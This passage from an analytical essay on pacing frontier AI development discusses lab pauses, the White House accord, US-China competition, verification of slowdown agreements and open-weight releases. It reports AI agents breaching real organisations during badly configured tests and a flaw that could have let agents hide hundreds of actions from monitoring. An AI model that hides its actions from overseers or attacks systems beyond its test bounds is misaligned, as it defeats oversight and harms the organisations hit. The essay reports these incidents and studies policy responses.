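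Anthropic slowed part of its work too. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

### Did rivals follow or gain?

Anthropic announced its pauses 13 days after OpenAI did, but it had had its own incidents, so there is little reason to think it was following OpenAI. Each company slowed down after its models had attacked real organisations. If it had continued, it could have lost customers or been sued, whatever its rival did. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work in a close race, but not that two developers could keep an agreement when neither has just had an accident.

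The 11-day pause also gave up little progress. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, 11 days of progress lengthens the tasks a model can do by about 5%. The pause lasted about a fifth as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, and training is only one part of developing and selling a model. A six-month pause would be a much harder test of whether rivals can slow down.

Rivals kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But Anthropic must have finished nearly all of the model's training before the pause began. Any advantage competitors gained from the pause would show up in later models, where 11 days of extra progress would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than the pause did, because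 customers who wanted a better model that month could buy one elsewhere.

OpenAI's work during the second pause also helped others. Its agents led it to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

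### Proposals to pace the frontier

Some people inside the industry want a more general slowdown. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, Fudenberg and Koh report. This is more modest than calling for an immediate pause, and sensible if governments can't yet check whether others have slowed down.

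Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a broader proposal in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate on it. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

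Letting evaluators see unreleased models would address the secrecy problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a rival would learn of a secret race sooner. Promising this access costs little commercially, which may be why both companies could do it quickly. Limiting the pace of development would cost much more, and Altman agreed to that in principle.

Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The model can't rule this out. Its firms often earn more when both slow down, but it doesn't include new competitors that a rule might keep out or customers who would have to wait for better products.

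On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to adopt four layers of controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Audits could still make a race less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Holding every developer to the same limit on research would lower it much further.

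The companies must hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors can help rivals slow down only if they can examine models still in development. An auditor who only checks that a company has a safety committee couldn't tell a rival whether that company is racing in secret.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November (Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If an American company's escaped agents attacked a Chinese bank, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing that it was an accident. But Beijing would have to believe the warning, and trust was low by early December, when unnamed American sources were blaming hackers linked to China for breaches at several US agencies.

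### Would followers use a pause to catch up?

The usual objection is that American developers can't slow down because Chinese ones won't. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and said every month counted, according to 80,000 Hours. OpenAI likewise predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that the strongest hacking abilities won't stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

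A pause that lets a follower catch up could also remove one of its reasons for caution. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable, the follower may avoid using a risky technology until it catches up.

Slowing the leaders could also slow their followers, who depend partly on them. 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing down, expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in data centres abroad. They also train their own models on the answers of American ones. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would eventually have no better models to copy.

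A pause need not slow down a follower that is six and a half months behind at first, because it can keep copying models that American developers have already released. A three-month pause could therefore cut the lead to three and a half months, however dependent the follower is. Dependence makes a bigger difference in a long pause. If the follower moved at half speed once it had caught up and had nothing left to copy, it would be 2.75 months ahead after a year's pause, compared with 5.5 months if it could keep up its earlier speed alone.

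A pause in American training wouldn't take away the chips that Chinese companies already use, and it might even leave more for them to rent. It would limit their access to chips only if governments also restricted sales and rentals. Such restrictions can have an effect. When Malaysia began requiring export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

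Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, the United States could push China into a race by rushing ahead itself. But even if China doesn't race to superintelligence, competition for programmers' business is enough to lead Chinese companies, like American ones, to build models that are better at hacking.

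Losing the American lead matters less to a hospital trying to keep criminals out than to a government, because the hospital is in danger once criminals can get a model capable of breaking in, wherever it comes from. An American pause hardly changes when Chinese developers will match today's best models if they work independently, but it may delay their later models if they depend on American progress. The hospital's main loss from a pause is that better defensive tools also arrive later.

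Anthropic's new defences against copying could show how much Chinese developers depend on American models. If the defences really cut the reasoning data that copiers get by 90% or more, and other developers achieve the same, Chinese models should improve more slowly over the following months. If the models keep improving at the same rate without a large increase in chips, their developers probably need American models less than Washington claims. Tighter limits on chip rentals would allow a similar comparison.

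### What inspectors could check

Any agreement to slow down needs evidence of compliance that the other side will believe. Releases are the easiest to check, because outsiders can test a public model and governments can ask to test a restricted one. Large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But to learn whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or serving customers, inspectors need the operator's records or monitoring of the chips themselves.

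*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines a stricter agreement, which would halt research towards superintelligence. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so developers need big tests, which inspectors might detect. But Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, in which about half of the methods took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The analysis puts the total at around 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on model weights. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of eight chips or fewer.

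Improvements in hacking are especially hard to detect. A small team can make a model better at hacking by writing a better agent framework, without any further training, and extra training in hacking looks much like extra training in programming. An intelligence service that modifies an open-weight model for its own use never has to release the modified version. A limit on large training runs could therefore slow the next generation of models, but existing models could still become much better at breaking into networks.

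Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which aren't ready to use. Governments could reward whistleblowers or place auditors inside AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could search an AI company's code for forbidden research and report only violations, so that inspectors don't learn the company's trade secrets. Each measure has weaknesses. An auditor is another person who could leak secrets, and a company might trick the AI tool.

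Inspectors may need more than a company's records, because the company itself may not know everything its agents have done. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards in its working systems, but the two evaluators hadn't verified this.

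Fortunately, checks don't have to be perfect. In the repeated game, suppose that inspectors catch a cheating developer with probability c each quarter. Cheating doesn't pay when

c ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

With the earlier payoffs and a δ of 0.9, an 11% chance of detection per quarter is enough to deter cheating. False alarms are a bigger problem under permanent retaliation, because one mistake ends the agreement for good. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, the agreement lasts five years on average even if nobody cheats. A practical agreement would need a way to settle disputes and a milder punishment, such as racing for a few months and then returning to the agreement.

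### Keeping the models from criminals

Rival states might agree more easily on keeping hacking models from criminals than on how fast to develop them. Extortion gangs can attack hospitals in Shanghai as well as in Chicago, and neither government gains much by letting them use better tools. A government can also help restrict criminals' access without giving up its own hacking models. For instance, it could warn others about stolen accounts or test safeguards before a company publishes a model's weights.

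But governments don't all suffer equally when hacking tools spread. North Korea benefits, because it steals money through hacking. The operators of the key-stealing campaign that Amazon disrupted told their agents to leave out mainland China. If groups that China tolerates mostly attack foreigners, Beijing has less reason to stop them. Washington and Beijing may also disagree about who counts as a criminal, because some hackers work both for the state and for themselves.

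Open-weight models are the hardest issue. China's AI companies publish weights to win users. They would lose business by withholding them, while much of the benefit would go to potential hacking victims abroad. American companies that sell closed models would gain from the same restriction, so Beijing could reasonably suspect Washington of a commercial motive. Even if both governments agreed, a developer in a third country could still publish a comparable model.

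China would give up less under a narrower agreement on safeguards and timing. Z.ai decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which shows that a Chinese developer will accept at least a short delay. If both countries' developers gave the makers of important software a few months with each new model before publishing its weights, defenders everywhere could fix more flaws first. The delay would also be easy to check, since everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights.
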